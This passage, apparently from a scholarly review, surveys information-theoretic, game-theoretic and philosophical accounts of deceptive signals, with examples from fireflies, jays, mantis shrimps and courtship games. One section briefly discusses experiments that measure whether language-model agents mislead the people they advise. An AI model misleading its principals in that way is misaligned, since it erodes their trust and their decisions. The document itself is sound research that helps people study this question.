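Davis agrees with much of the argument but is still willing to call an individual signal deceptive. His example is a public health agency that advises people not to buy masks during a pandemic, because panic buying would leave too few for doctors. If the advice leads people to act in the best way, the code has low distortion, whatever people now believe about masks. Davis wants to distinguish beliefs that reflect the world from "maps optimized to control other agents' decisions". Rate-distortion theory can't make this distinction,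 because it goes directly from states to acts.

One commenter on the post replied that the agency's strategy looks good only in an artificially limited model, because a real agency would lose credibility and so have less influence over how people act on its next announcement. Another commenter thought that a full theory of lying would need many players, many rounds, and punishment. Both points are fair, but they concern the consequences of misleading people, and the agency would have misled them even if nobody ever caught it.

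A third comment, more useful for deciding what to measure, is that most speakers use a language in a way that helps listeners who take it at face value, while a few exploit those listeners. Suppose nine speakers in ten always say truthfully which of two equally likely states holds, the tenth always says the opposite, and a listener can't tell them apart. If she is calibrated, she gains 0.53 bits per statement on average, so she is better off listening. But she loses 2.32 bits whenever the tenth speaker talks, and if she could identify him she would gain a full bit from every statement. An average over the whole channel hides him. It would also hide a hungry *Photuris* female, as long as enough of the flashes come from *Photinus* females to make approaching worthwhile.

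### Deception as an attack on a channel

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, also start from the channel, but they treat the deceiver as someone who attacks it. Kopp and Andrew Borden, a mathematician, had independently arrived at the underlying model in 1999. It builds on Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel,

C = W log₂ (1 + S/N),

where W is the bandwidth, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. The model has four classes of deception:

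- *Degradation* hides information in noise. Camouflage does this by weakening the signal, and flooding someone with irrelevant documents does it by adding noise.
- *Denial* removes the bandwidth by disabling the victim's means of observing, as a squid does when it squirts ink at a predator.
- *Corruption* substitutes a false message that resembles a real one. Examples are deepfakes and moths that look like wasps.
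- *Subversion* changes how the victim processes information, as political spin does when it persuades people to reinterpret an unwelcome fact.

Capacity is a reasonable measure for the first two classes. A signal 15 times as strong as the noise can carry 4 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth, and five times as much noise reduces this to 2 bits. But a loss of capacity mostly measures how much information is withheld. A predator in a cloud of ink knows that it can't see. Kopp and colleagues define deception as an action or intentional inaction that aims to produce or maintain a false belief, and ink fits this definition only if it keeps the predator from correcting a mistake.

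For corruption, they measure how similar the false message is to a real one. One method they describe uses file compression. If a fake contains few phrases that the original lacks, the two compressed together take up little more space than the original compressed alone. A fraudulent invoice that changes only the bank account number would score as almost identical to the real one, which helps explain why people pay it. But a corrected invoice with a new and genuine account number would score the same, so similarity indicates whether a message can pass as real but not whether it is false.

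Kopp and colleagues then simulated the effect of deception on cooperation. Fifty software agents played a prisoner's dilemma in randomly matched pairs, with the same payoffs as in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment. Each agent remembered its last three opponents' moves, but not who had made them, and many strategies used this memory to choose the next move. In each generation, two offspring replaced the two lowest-scoring agents, and high-scoring agents were more likely to reproduce. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times per setting, for 5,001 steps each.

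They modeled two of the classes. Degradation replaced the victim's three remembered moves with random ones, and corruption changed every remembered defection into cooperation. A deceiver deceived its victim in every game and lost a fixed amount of payoff each time, even if the deception had no effect.

When deception had no cost, deceivers who always defected took over along with defectors who did not deceive. This took just over 2,600 generations with degradation and just over 500 with corruption. Degradation could not persist at costs above about 0.2, but corruption could establish itself at costs up to about 0.9. Corruption presumably did better because it always makes the victim more trusting, while the random memories created by degradation may also make the victim suspicious.

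When the cost of deception was low, honest defectors benefited most, because the deceivers disrupted cooperation and the honest defectors did not bear that cost. According to Monash Lens' *We made deceptive robots to see why fake news spreads*, a summary by the researchers, this required deceivers to make up less than 1% of the population. In a population of 50, that is an average of less than half an agent, so at least half the time there must have been no deceivers.

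The researchers present these results as a model of fake news, and suggest raising the cost of spreading it. The simulation supports this less strongly than they imply. The agents exchange no messages, and the program never calculates a capacity or a similarity. It overwrites the victims' memories, so the results show what happens if deception works. The victims also can't recognize a failed attempt or learn to distrust their memories.

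With corruption, defectors spread and declined in waves that closely fit the kind of model epidemiologists use. The close fit is weak evidence of realism, because the model has a separate coefficient for every group of agents and every pair of groups. In *Going deep*, Kopp (2025) still says that the models accurately reproduce deceptions, but acknowledges that how people form and change beliefs can be difficult to describe mathematically.

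### Acts and payoffs for language agents

Researchers would need a fixed set of acts and known payoffs to apply either method to agents that use natural language. Martínez's distortion measure requires a payoff for every combination of state and act, and the simulation requires a game in which the victim's next move depends on what it remembers. Calculating the rate, I(S;A), would require only a record of which act followed which state, so the wording of the messages would not matter.

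Some experiments come close to this. The language-model managers in *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) write reviews that cost them nothing and also allocate capital, so researchers can compare the two. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) has a language model advise a receiver with different preferences once, in unrestricted language. Ordinary conversations are harder to analyze this way. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom might see a doctor, buy a drug, ask a friend or do nothing, and nobody has specified what each of these is worth to the person, let alone to the chatbot.

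## Why do dishonest signals persist in nature, and how common are they?

Unlike ordinary conversations, animal signals have payoffs defined by natural selection. An animal benefits from an act if the act increases its *fitness*, the representation of its genes in later generations. It is puzzling that dishonest signals persist, because if lying increases a sender's fitness, it should spread until receivers do better by ignoring the signal, and then no sender gains by sending it.

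### Signals, cues and manipulation

Many biologists call something a signal only if it evolved because it conveys information. A *cue* conveys information without having evolved for that purpose. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, uses the rattlesnake as an example of both. Rattling probably evolved to ward off predators by indicating that the snake is venomous, so it is a signal. But the rattle also clicks faster when the snake is warm, and a warm snake is more agile and dangerous. California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warm snake's rattle, so for them the click rate is a cue. A cue can mislead, but on a functional definition it is deceptive only if it persists partly because it misleads others.

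Biologists have disagreed about whether signals inform receivers at all. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, date the dispute to a 1978 paper by Richard Dawkins and John Krebs. Dawkins and Krebs attacked what they called the classical view, that both sides gain from clear and informative signals. They argued that selection favors whatever helps the individual sender, so a signal is an attempt to manipulate the receiver. "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information," they wrote. The ethologist Robert Hinde complained that they had attacked a straw man.

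Searcy and Nowicki think the attack discredited the cooperative view anyway, but they find a critical flaw in the alternative view, that signals manipulate receivers. If a signal contains no useful information on average, receivers should evolve to ignore it, and the manipulation should stop working. Krebs and Dawkins partly conceded this in 1984, when they described receivers as "mind-readers" that use statistical regularities to predict what a sender will do.

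Font and Carazo (2010), in *Animals in translation*, combine the two views. Senders signal because of how it affects receivers, and receivers respond because they can extract useful information, often against the sender's interests. This seems the most sensible position, and it fits the functional definition of deception.

Manipulation in this sense need not be dishonest or even harmful. Males of some *Engystomops* frog species add a "chuck" to their mating call, which makes it more attractive to females. Females of a related species also prefer calls with chucks, although their own males never produce them. The preference therefore seems to be older than the chuck, and males have exploited it. Defenders of the manipulation view cite these frogs as a case where females lose nothing by responding.

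### A definition for fieldwork

Searcy and Nowicki adapt a definition from the psychologist Robert Mitchell. On their version, deceit occurs when

- a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler;
- the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if Y meant X;
- X is not the case.

An alarm call means "predator" in this sense because animals usually call when there is a predator and listeners respond by fleeing. A false alarm is deceit if it benefits the caller and an error otherwise. Unlike Skyrms's definition, this one doesn't require the receiver to lose anything.

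They don't count withholding information as deceit. If an animal calls only when it finds more food than it can eat, its silence about smaller finds doesn't break its convention, even though its companions would like to hear about those too.

The definition is easier to apply in the field than the measures in bits because it needs no probabilities. A researcher still has to establish the actual state, the normal use of the signal, and the benefit to the sender. Normal use is hard to establish because nobody can be certain what receivers need to know. For example, female frogs may prefer deep croaks, and larger males may croak more deeply, but the females might be choosing older males. Searcy and Nowicki suggest measuring whether females benefit from mating with larger males or with older ones.

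### What a display costs

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals can be honest because they burden the signaler. A peacock's train exposes him to predators, so a male that survives with a large one has demonstrated his quality. Early genetic models counted against this idea. Alan Grafen revived it in 1990 with models in which the signal is a greater burden for low-quality males than for high-quality ones. His models convinced many biologists that animal signals should generally be honest.

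The courtship game shows what happens when the cost of displaying is too low for complete honesty. The payoffs come from Shea and colleagues, who adapted the game from work by Zollman and others. Each pair gives the male's payoff and then the female's, before the cost of displaying is subtracted.

| Male's quality | She mates | She refuses | Cost of display to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1/4 |
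| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2 |

A female who refuses still gets 1, since she can mate in other circumstances. At equilibrium, females accept half of the displaying males and refuse all the others. One can check each player in turn:

- A **low-quality male** who displays gets 2 half the time and 1 half the time, minus 1/2, which is 1. If he doesn't display, he also gets 1, so he cannot gain by changing.
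- A **high-quality male** who displays gets 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. He would get 1 by not displaying, so he always displays.
- A **female who sees a display** has an even chance of a high-quality male. Mating is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1, the same as refusing, so accepting half the time is as good as anything else she could do.
- A **female who sees no display** knows that the male is low quality. Mating would give her 0 and refusing gives her 1, so she refuses.

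No male and no female can do better by changing strategy alone, even though half of all displays come from low-quality males.

The costs of displaying don't affect how many males lie. Females are indifferent between accepting and refusing only if half of the displaying males are high quality. With three low-quality males for every high-quality one, this means that one low-quality male in three displays. If the cost to low-quality males rose from 1/2 to 3/4, just as many of them would display at the new equilibrium. Females would accept three displays in four instead of one in two, which would exactly compensate low-quality males for the higher cost.

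The display also has no value to the females, although it carries 0.311 bits of information. Their average payoff at this equilibrium is 1, the same as they would get by refusing every male. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by assessing it than by ignoring it, so this display narrowly fails their test. Low-quality males also gain nothing from it on average, so only high-quality males benefit, by 1/4.

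If displaying took more from low-quality males than the 1 they gain by being accepted, they would stop. Females could then accept every display, and the system would be completely honest. For example, if displaying took 1.25, a low-quality male would get 0.75 by displaying and 1 by not displaying. No low-quality male would display, so none would actually lose the 1.25. High-quality males would keep displaying, and they would not need to lose anything by it.

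Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, therefore argue that the potential cost of a dishonest signal prevents cheating, rather than the cost of an honest one. They cite the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, in which more broken facial markings indicate a better fighter. The markings probably cost very little to produce, but a weak wasp with a strong wasp's markings suffers more aggression from other wasps. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) shows that an honest signal can even have a negative cost, meaning that sending it would benefit the sender whatever the receiver did. Costly signals can still be honest for Zahavi's reason, but according to Chisausky and colleagues, he was wrong to think that honest signals always work this way.

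### How lying limits itself

In the courtship game, the share of low-quality males that display tends to return to one third. If it rose to a half, only 40% of displaying males would be high quality, and accepting a display would be worth 0.8 to a female, less than the 1 she gets by refusing. Females would then accept fewer than half of displays, and low-quality males would lose by displaying. If the share fell to a sixth, two-thirds of displaying males would be high quality, and accepting would be worth 1.33. Females would accept more often, and low-quality males would again gain by displaying.

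This correction can overshoot and produce a cycle, as in Kane and Zollman's game between parents and children. When only needy children signal, parents should respond, but then healthy children should signal too, so parents should stop responding. In the replicator dynamics, a population with only these strategies circles the equilibrium without reaching it. Random variation in real populations could in principle push them off this circle. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, simulated individual agents with such randomness and found that partly honest equilibria were still attainable and stable under a range of signal costs.

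Stability alone doesn't show that evolution would produce such an equilibrium. To test this, Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 random versions of their game in which complete honesty was stable, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the games, hardly any populations became honest. They repeated this with games in which signaling reduced fitness too little to sustain complete honesty, and partial honesty evolved much more often than complete honesty had. It also evolved far more often than complete honesty when children could choose between a signal that reduced their fitness slightly and one that reduced it a lot. These simulations make partial honesty plausible, but they draw fitness losses and gains at random, and nobody knows whether those in nature are distributed even roughly the same way.

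In 1997, Carl Bergstrom and colleagues identified another problem with complete honesty. It can require signals so burdensome that both sides would be better off if the signals had never evolved. Researchers who look for large burdens on signalers often don't find them. In most bird species, for instance, begging places little burden on chicks, according to Zollman in Scientific American's *Hunger Game*.

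Even with self-correction, deception can be the rule if receivers gain enough from honest signals and lose little from false ones, as Searcy and Nowicki point out. If a high-quality mate were worth 3 to a female instead of 2, she would break even when only a third of displaying males were high quality, so two-thirds of low-quality males would display and most displays would be dishonest. Each lie would also mislead a calibrated female less. A low-quality male's display would change her log score by −0.17 bits instead of −0.585, and the mutual information would drop from 0.311 to 0.12 bits.

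Alarm calls are an extreme case. If ignoring a real alarm harms a bird 100 times as much as fleeing from a false one, the bird should flee as long as more than one call in 101 is genuine. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but when the harms are this unequal, birds do better to keep fleeing even if most calls are false, which makes a false alarm a good way to steal food.

Receivers can do better if they can tell senders apart. They might remember who has deceived them and ignore only those individuals, which Searcy and Nowicki call "individually directed skepticism". A sender that lies then loses some future influence, even if sending the signal does it no other harm.

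### What researchers have observed

Mantis shrimps that have just molted threaten opponents even though their new shells are too soft for them to back up the threat. The behavioral ecologists Roy Caldwell and Rick Steger first observed this bluffing, and Eldridge Adams later watched hundreds of confrontations, according to a University of Rochester news release. Researchers can fairly easily establish a mantis shrimp's true state because they can see whether it has molted. The threat's normal use is also clear, because a mantis shrimp with a hard shell can carry it out. The receiver of a bluff loses a contest that it could have won. Most biologists had thought that bluffing within a species should be rare or impossible, but Adams concluded that theory gives no reason to expect complete honesty.

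Yirka (2012), in *Research duo finds crayfish use deception to ward off other males*, reports that Michael Angilletta and Robbie Wilson found male crayfish using claw size to bluff their way out of fights. The signaler's state is harder to establish here, because claw size is visible and strength is not. The same problem arises with male fiddler crabs, which can replace a lost claw with a weaker one. To show that such a claw is a dishonest signal, a researcher has to measure strength separately and show that rivals respond to size.

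**Siberian jays** live in groups and give warning calls when they see a perched predator. Neighbors that intrude on a territory sometimes give the same calls when there is no predator, to get at the food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warning calls to breeding birds in the wild. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger. Playback lets the experimenter control the state, since the calls can be played with no predator present, and the receiver's loss is time away from food. Because the breeders also discounted calls from strangers, they may simply distrust any bird that has never belonged to their group, rather than remember who has deceived them. The experiment does not measure how often neighbors give false calls.

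False alarms also work between species. Pied babblers defend themselves better against predators by responding to the alarm calls of drongos, another African bird. But drongos sometimes give false alarms and steal the babblers' food. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* describes the stolen food as a loss the babblers must tolerate in return for the genuine warnings.

The evidence for **golden snub-nosed monkeys** is weaker. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found that apparently deceptive alarm calls were more frequent when competition for food was high, and that females gave them more often than other individuals. But calls outside the feeding site were more likely to be missed, because observers recorded them there while video was used inside. The researchers also did not compare the sound of these calls with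 that of alarms set off by real disturbances, or play the calls back to see whether monkeys responded in the same way. The call might also be a general alert or a sign of distress during competition rather than a warning of danger, in which case a call without a predator would not be false.

Female ***Photuris* fireflies** lure male *Photinus* by mimicking the flashes of *Photinus* females, as James Lloyd demonstrated in work published from 1965 onward. The signaled state is the female's species, which researchers can identify, and a deceived male loses his life. Searcy and Nowicki mostly leave such cases out of their book because nobody would expect predator and prey to communicate cooperatively. Chisausky and colleagues attribute the persistence of the anglerfish's lure to its rarity. Its victims meet so much real food that selection has not made them avoid the lure. The firefly mimicry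 may persist for the same reason, provided that most of the flashes male *Photinus* approach come from their own females.

### How common is dishonesty?

These cases show that dishonest signals exist, but not how common they are. According to Stegmann, the consensus is that most animal signals are reliable on average, which still allows frequent dishonesty, as the courtship game shows. Searcy and Nowicki conclude that theory allows some dishonesty in most types of signaling system. They exclude one-time observations, such as a 19th-century correspondent's stories about a hypocritical King Charles spaniel, because a single incident can't show how often something happens.

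Counting threats that aren't carried out will exaggerate the amount of dishonesty if the count leaves out the opponent's response. Early studies of threat displays found that they predicted attacks poorly, which suggested that many threats were bluffs. But a hermit crab that raises its claws or legs at an intruder has no need to attack if the intruder retreats, so a sincere threat that works looks just like a bluff.

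Partial honesty is hard to confirm for similar reasons. Hugh Drummond, who studies blue-footed boobies, told Scientific American that parents sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it. The delay may occur because parents respond to begging only some of the time, or because they are waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up.

### Measuring animal signals in bits

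Biologists have used information theory on animal signals since the 1950s. J. B. S. Haldane and Helen Spurway made an early estimate of the information in the honeybee's dance, which indicates the direction and distance of food. In 1965 Hazlett and Bossert recorded 6,138 displays by hermit crabs and calculated the entropy of the whole repertoire. Major extensions of the claw made up 1,121 of these, giving that display a probability of 0.18 and a surprisal of 2.45 bits. These quantities don't measure dishonesty, because the entropy of a repertoire depends on how varied the displays are and would be the same if every threat were a bluff.

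Measuring dishonesty requires knowing how often senders use each signal in each state. In Stegmann's invented example with red deer, half of all stags are strong. Strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time and weak ones 5% of the time. A rival that hears frequent roaring should lower his probability of a weak opponent from 0.5 to 0.06. If the opponent is in fact weak, the rival's log score falls by 3.1 bits. A weak stag would roar frequently in one encounter in 40, and roaring would still carry 0.48 bits of mutual information about strength. Field data of the same form would allow this calculation for any of the bluffs and false alarms above, if the receivers were calibrated.

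Font and Carazo list reasons such figures are hard to obtain. If the animals distinguish more kinds of behavior than the observer does, the observer will probably underestimate the amount of information. The amount also depends on what the receiver already knew. When a male repeats a territorial call, a listener learns almost nothing new from the later calls, although they mean the same as the first.

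Breeding jays respond differently to the same call depending on who gives it. A researcher who pooled all callers would get a single posterior that describes neither the breeders' trust in former group members nor their distrust of neighbors. Flight and return times show which callers the breeders trust more, but converting those times into probabilities would require knowing what a bird loses by fleeing and risks by staying.

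## Can a signal deceive a receiver who expects deceit?

For many generations, male *Photinus* fireflies have lived with predators that copy the mating flash. They may therefore respond to a flash much as they would if they knew how often it comes from a predator. If so, it is less clear that the flash deceives them. Some philosophers have answered that it doesn't, while others have answered that a signal can have a false meaning even when it makes the receiver's probabilities more accurate.

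### The firefly problem

The LessWrong post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a numerical example. A male explores a new patch of forest, which contains a female ready to mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash raises the probability of a mate to 1. Then predators start copying the flash. A male that still responds in the old way lowers the probability he assigns to a predator from 1/6 to 0 just as he is about to meet one, so the flash misleads him to the predator's benefit.

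Selection then favors males that respond as if they knew about the copying. If all predators flash, a flash rules out only the empty patch, so the probabilities of (mate, predator, nothing) change from (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3, 0). Mates remain twice as likely as predators.

When a predator sends the flash, it doubles the probability the male assigns to the actual state, which raises his log score by 1 bit. He also becomes more accurate under the Brier and spherical rules. If mates were nine times as common as predators, the flash would count as misleading under the Brier rule, but only because that rule can penalize ruling out a false state. The male will still approach as long as his loss from death is less than twice his gain from mating, so the predator can continue to lure him.

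Fallis and Lewis accepted in 2019 that the flash is then no longer deceptive. They thought it was deceptive when the mimicry began, but that at equilibrium the predator is only being sneaky, like someone who doesn't reveal the whole truth. Skyrms had already noted that one can read the flash as "I am the kind who sends this signal", which is true, and had called that a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith replied that telling half the truth differs from telling a half-truth.

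Fallis and Lewis considered two ways to avoid this conclusion. The first is to say that a signal can mislead without making anyone less accurate, but then the empty cup would count as misleading the player looking for the ball. The second is to say that deception only requires keeping someone from learning more. Some researchers accept this, but most philosophers call it keeping someone in the dark.

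Their answer costs more than a favorite example. Suppose that only a fraction f of predators copy the flash. For a calibrated male, the probability of a predator after a flash is

(1/6 × f) / (1/3 + 1/6 × f) = f / (2 + f),

which is below the initial 1/6 whenever f is less than 0.4. If a fifth of predators copy the flash, the probability falls from 0.167 to 0.091, and the male loses 0.87 bits when he meets one of them. So predators that copy the flash a fifth of the time deceive him, while predators that copy it every time do not. The courtship bluff counts as deceptive for the same reason. A low-quality male's display lowers the probability of his actual type from 3/4 to 1/2, but only because most males like him don't display. It seems wrong that a sender could stop deceiving by using the false signal more often.

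### Dividing up the states

Whether the flash counts as deceptive also depends on how the states are defined. Suppose only a fifth of predators are hungry, and all the hungry ones flash. If "predator" is a single state, the flash again lowers the male's log score by 0.87 bits. But Skyrms and Barrett treat hungry and uninterested predators as separate states. The probability of a hungry predator then rises from 1/30 to 1/11, so the same flash improves the male's log score by 1.45 bits.

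A commenter on the LessWrong post gives a human example. Suppose one person in fifty is an evil liar. Everyone else tells the truth, and half of them are good and half evil. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. The probability that he is an evil liar has doubled, from 2% to 4%, so if he is one, his answer has made your belief about that more accurate. But the probability that he is evil has dropped from 51% to 4%, which is what matters if you are deciding whether to be friends with him.

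One could reasonably separate only the states that call for different responses, which would make the evil liar's answer misleading. But this doesn't help with the fireflies, because a hungry predator is much more dangerous than an uninterested one.

Another commenter's example does not depend on grouping the states. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two-thirds of witnesses are helpful and point toward it, while the rest are hostile and point the opposite way. If the object is north and a hostile witness says "south", the probability of south rises from 1/4 to 2/3, and the seeker heads directly away from the object. But the probability of north also rises, from 1/4 to 1/3, so the log score improves by 0.415 bits. The seeker's accuracy falls under both the Brier and spherical rules. This counts against the log rule, which ignores how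 much probability has moved to one false state.

Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds about mimicry. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they still held that the receiver learns something true, that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they now argued that mimicry misleads and deceives him, and they used a new account of what signals mean to explain how. They also argued that earlier accounts of meaning misclassify some signals.

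### Informational and functional content

Skyrms defines the propositional content of a signal as the list of states it leaves possible, joined by "or". Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014), shows that such content can never be false. If a sender ever uses a signal in a state, that state has a probability above zero given the signal, so it is on the list. The flash would mean "mate or hungry predator", which is true whoever sends it. The courtship display would have no propositional content, because it rules nothing out.

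Shea and colleagues separate two kinds of content. The *informational content* of a signal is the true posterior. The *functional content* records which states explain why both sides keep using the signal as they do. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Find each side's baseline, which is its average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always chooses the act that is best for it on average.
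2. For each state, find what each side gets from the receiver's response to the signal. If either side gets no more than its baseline, the state's entry is zero.
3. Otherwise, take the smaller of the two gains and multiply it by the state's posterior probability.
4. Rescale the entries so that they add up to 1.

In the courtship game, a female who ignored displays would do best to refuse every male, so the baseline payoff is 1 for both sides. At equilibrium she accepts half of displays. If the male is high quality, each of them gets 1.5 on average before the cost of the display, a gain of 0.5. If he is low quality, he still gets 1.5 but she gets only 0.5, which is below her baseline. The entry for high quality is 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the entry for low quality is 0, which rescale to (1, 0). The display's informational content is (1/2, 1/2), but its functional content is "high quality". When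 a low-quality male displays, that functional content is false, even if the female knows exactly how often males bluff.

Shea and colleagues count this as deception only if the female acts on the false content, to the male's benefit and her loss. If she refuses, he has only attempted to deceive her. Low-quality males display in a quarter of encounters, and females accept half of these displays, so deception occurs in one encounter out of eight.

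The same calculation gives a different result for Skyrms's game with terrestrial, amphibious and aquatic females. The baselines are 6.7 for the male and 4 for the female. After M1 in the pooled system, he gets 8 and she gets 10 whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. Each gains the same amount in both states, so the functional content is (1/2, 1/2, 0), the same as the informational content. M1 means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is always true when it is sent. Shea and colleagues call this strategic withholding of information, "a phenomenon quite distinct from deception".

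A signal can also have true functional content and still make the receiver's beliefs less accurate. In the mixed system, the formula gives M1 a functional content of (7/9, 2/9, 0), which again amounts to "terrestrial or amphibious". M1 is therefore true when an amphibious female sends it, although it lowers the probability of her actual type.

Skyrms and Barrett work through the firefly case themselves. They assume that without a flash the male wouldn't approach anything, because he wouldn't know which blade of grass to go to. Both sides gain from a flash only if the sender is a *Photinus* female ready to mate, since when the sender is a hungry predator, the predator gains but the male does not. So the flash means "*Photinus*, ready to mate", and a predator's flash is false however well the males have adapted.

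This result is right for the fireflies, but a signal can also be false when nobody is deceiving anyone. Shea and colleagues describe two players with identical payoffs who have only two signals for three equally likely states. The sender uses M1 for the first two states, and the receiver's response is worth 7 in the first and 4 in the second. Their baseline is also 4, so the second state's entry is zero and M1 means only the first state. M1 is therefore false when sent in the second state, although the players' interests are the same and the sender has no better signal. If the second state's payoff were 4.1, M1 would mean "the first state or the second" and would be true.

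Shea and colleagues acknowledge another problem with the baseline. In some games with costly signals, both sides end up worse off than they would with no signaling. No state then gives both sides more than their baseline, so an honest, fully informative signal has no functional content.

### Meaning from honest use

Birch defines a signal's propositional content as the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a hypothetical honest population in which each state has its own signal. He considers the alternative that a signal means whatever it has the function of indicating, which would make a false signal a malfunction. That might work for errors in perception, but a bluffing animal isn't malfunctioning, because it is doing what selection favors.

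Birch applies his proposal to a game between a needy or healthy animal and a potential donor, but it also works for the courtship bluff. There is no separating equilibrium when a display costs low-quality males 1/2. Raising that cost to 1 would create a separating equilibrium in which only high-quality males display. For only low-quality males to display, displaying would have to *benefit* them by at least 1. That is a larger change, so the display means "high quality" under Birch's proposal.

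In the three-state game, full disclosure is already an equilibrium, since a female cannot bring the male to the beach if no signal leads him there. In the separating equilibrium nearest the mixed system, M1 means "terrestrial", so an amphibious female who sends M1 sends a false signal. This result agrees with the accuracy measures and disagrees with functional content. In the pooled system, however, M1 could just as easily come to mean "amphibious" as "terrestrial", so Birch's account does not determine its content. He describes a similar difficulty with 100 states and 99 signals, where 98 signals have an obvious meaning but no separating equilibrium is uniquely nearest.

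The firefly case has three states and only two signals, a flash and no flash. A separating equilibrium is possible only if predators and empty patches count as one state, "no mate here". Birch calls the choice of states the *partition problem* and says he has no solution. Vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give their leopard alarm call when they see a cheetah. The call may be false if leopards and cheetahs are different states, but it is true if both count as "large cats".

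Skyrms and Barrett look for honest use that already exists, so they don't need a hypothetical population. In their model, nature first chooses a context and then a state within it. For the male firefly, one context is an encounter with his own species, where both sides have the same interests, and another is an encounter with a predator. The flash gets its meaning from how senders and receivers behave in the common-interest context. Deception is possible because the male cannot tell which context he is in. If he knew the sender's interests were opposed to his, as a buyer does with a used-car salesman, the signal should tell him nothing.

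On this account, "wolf" would keep its meaning even if false cries became more common than in the fable. But the proposal fits the other two cases less well. In the courtship game, the male and female have the same interests only when he is high quality. That leaves a single state, with no other state for a signal to distinguish it from. In the three-state game, their interests fully coincide only when the female is aquatic, and aquatic females never send M1. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their account does not determine what a signal means when there is no suitable context.

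### Deception as mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte (2023) argue that deception is a kind of mimicry. On their account, a deceptive trait partially copies something else, the model, and its function is to cause the same representation in the receiver as the model would, but a false one. The predator's flash copies the flash of a *Photinus* female, and its function is to make the male represent a mate that isn't there. A low-quality male's display copies a high-quality male's in much the same way.

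Some mimicry isn't deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a predator that learns to avoid one also avoids the other. The predator can't tell which butterfly it is looking at, but it doesn't represent anything false. Artiga and Paternotte describe this as hiding the truth, and they would presumably classify M1 in the pooled system the same way.

Artiga and Paternotte think that game-theoretic models lead researchers toward the wrong kind of definition of deception. The players in these models have payoffs and respond to signals, but they don't have to represent anything. A researcher who defines deception within the model can therefore use only payoffs, policies and signals, and has to leave out the receiver's false picture of the world. Artiga and Paternotte still find the models useful for studying how deception evolves and for defining the content of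 signals.

One example is a double bluff. A speaker believes a road is very dangerous and knows that his listener distrusts him. He tells her the road is very dangerous so that she will believe it is safe. If he is right about the road, he deceives her with a true statement, so a definition that requires a false signal would miss this deception.

The example is weaker evidence against models that include the receiver's posterior. If the listener starts at even odds and is 90% sure that the speaker is saying the opposite of the truth, his warning lowers her log score by 2.32 bits. The drop is the same for any listener who distrusts an honest speaker that much. The log-score change registers the deception because it uses her resulting belief and ignores the sentence's meaning. Unlike the predator's flash, though, a double bluff cannot keep working on a calibrated receiver, because she would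 learn to believe a speaker who always told her the truth about roads.

The mimicry account also has difficulty with calibrated receivers. If an adapted male's brain simply registers "mate", his representation is false when he meets a predator. If it registers "probably a mate, possibly a predator", his representation seems correct. Artiga and Paternotte leave open what representations are, although they suggest a theory on which a brain state represents whatever its function is to detect. On that theory the male's representation would be false, but the theory is harder to apply to a poker player who knows exactly how often his opponent bluffs.

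They also suggest that raising the probability of a false representation may be enough for a signal to count as deceptive. This would cover the poker player, but it resembles the part of Skyrms's test that counts the empty cup as misleading, so the requirements of copying and function would have to exclude the harmless cases.

The table shows which signals each account classifies as misleading or false. A hungry predator sends the flash at equilibrium, when all hungry predators copy it.

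| Account | Predator's flash | M1 in the pooled system | Low-quality male's display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of accuracy (log rule) | No | No | Yes |
| Functional content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nearest separating equilibrium | Yes, if predators and empty patches are one state | Undetermined | Yes |
| Common-interest contexts | Yes | No answer | Unclear |
| Mimicry | Yes | No | Yes |

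Functional content and mimicry best fit ordinary judgments about whether a signal can deceive a receiver who expects deceit. They do so by relying on the payoffs that maintain the signal or on what the receiver's internal states represent, rather than on the receiver's probabilities.

### Sentences that already have meanings

In a signaling game, a signal gets its meaning only from the players' behavior. English speakers, however, use sentences that already have meanings before the conversation starts, and many of these sentences are new, so no equilibrium has had time to form around them.

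Accuracy measures use only the listener's probabilities before and after the statement and the actual state, so they don't require literal meanings. If a buyer expects a dealer to call every car sound, hearing "it's sound" doesn't change her probabilities, and the log-score change is zero whether or not the car is faulty. If it is faulty, the dealer has lied without misleading her. Economists can distinguish lying from misleading because they take literal meanings as given.

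Determining a signal's functional content would require the payoffs of every act in every state, a baseline, and a stable pattern of use. Even then, the result might not match the signal's meaning in English. Suppose one agent always states the opposite of the truth, the other reverses it, and both benefit. The functional content of "the road is safe" would then be that the road is dangerous, which is correct for their private code but isn't what the sentence means in English. Shea and colleagues don't claim that their two kinds of content cover everything language can mean.

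Applying Birch's account would require finding the nearest honest version of the agents' practice and dividing the world into states for each topic they discuss. When the agents use a public language, a simpler option is to ask what would be true if the speaker were using the words in the ordinary way.

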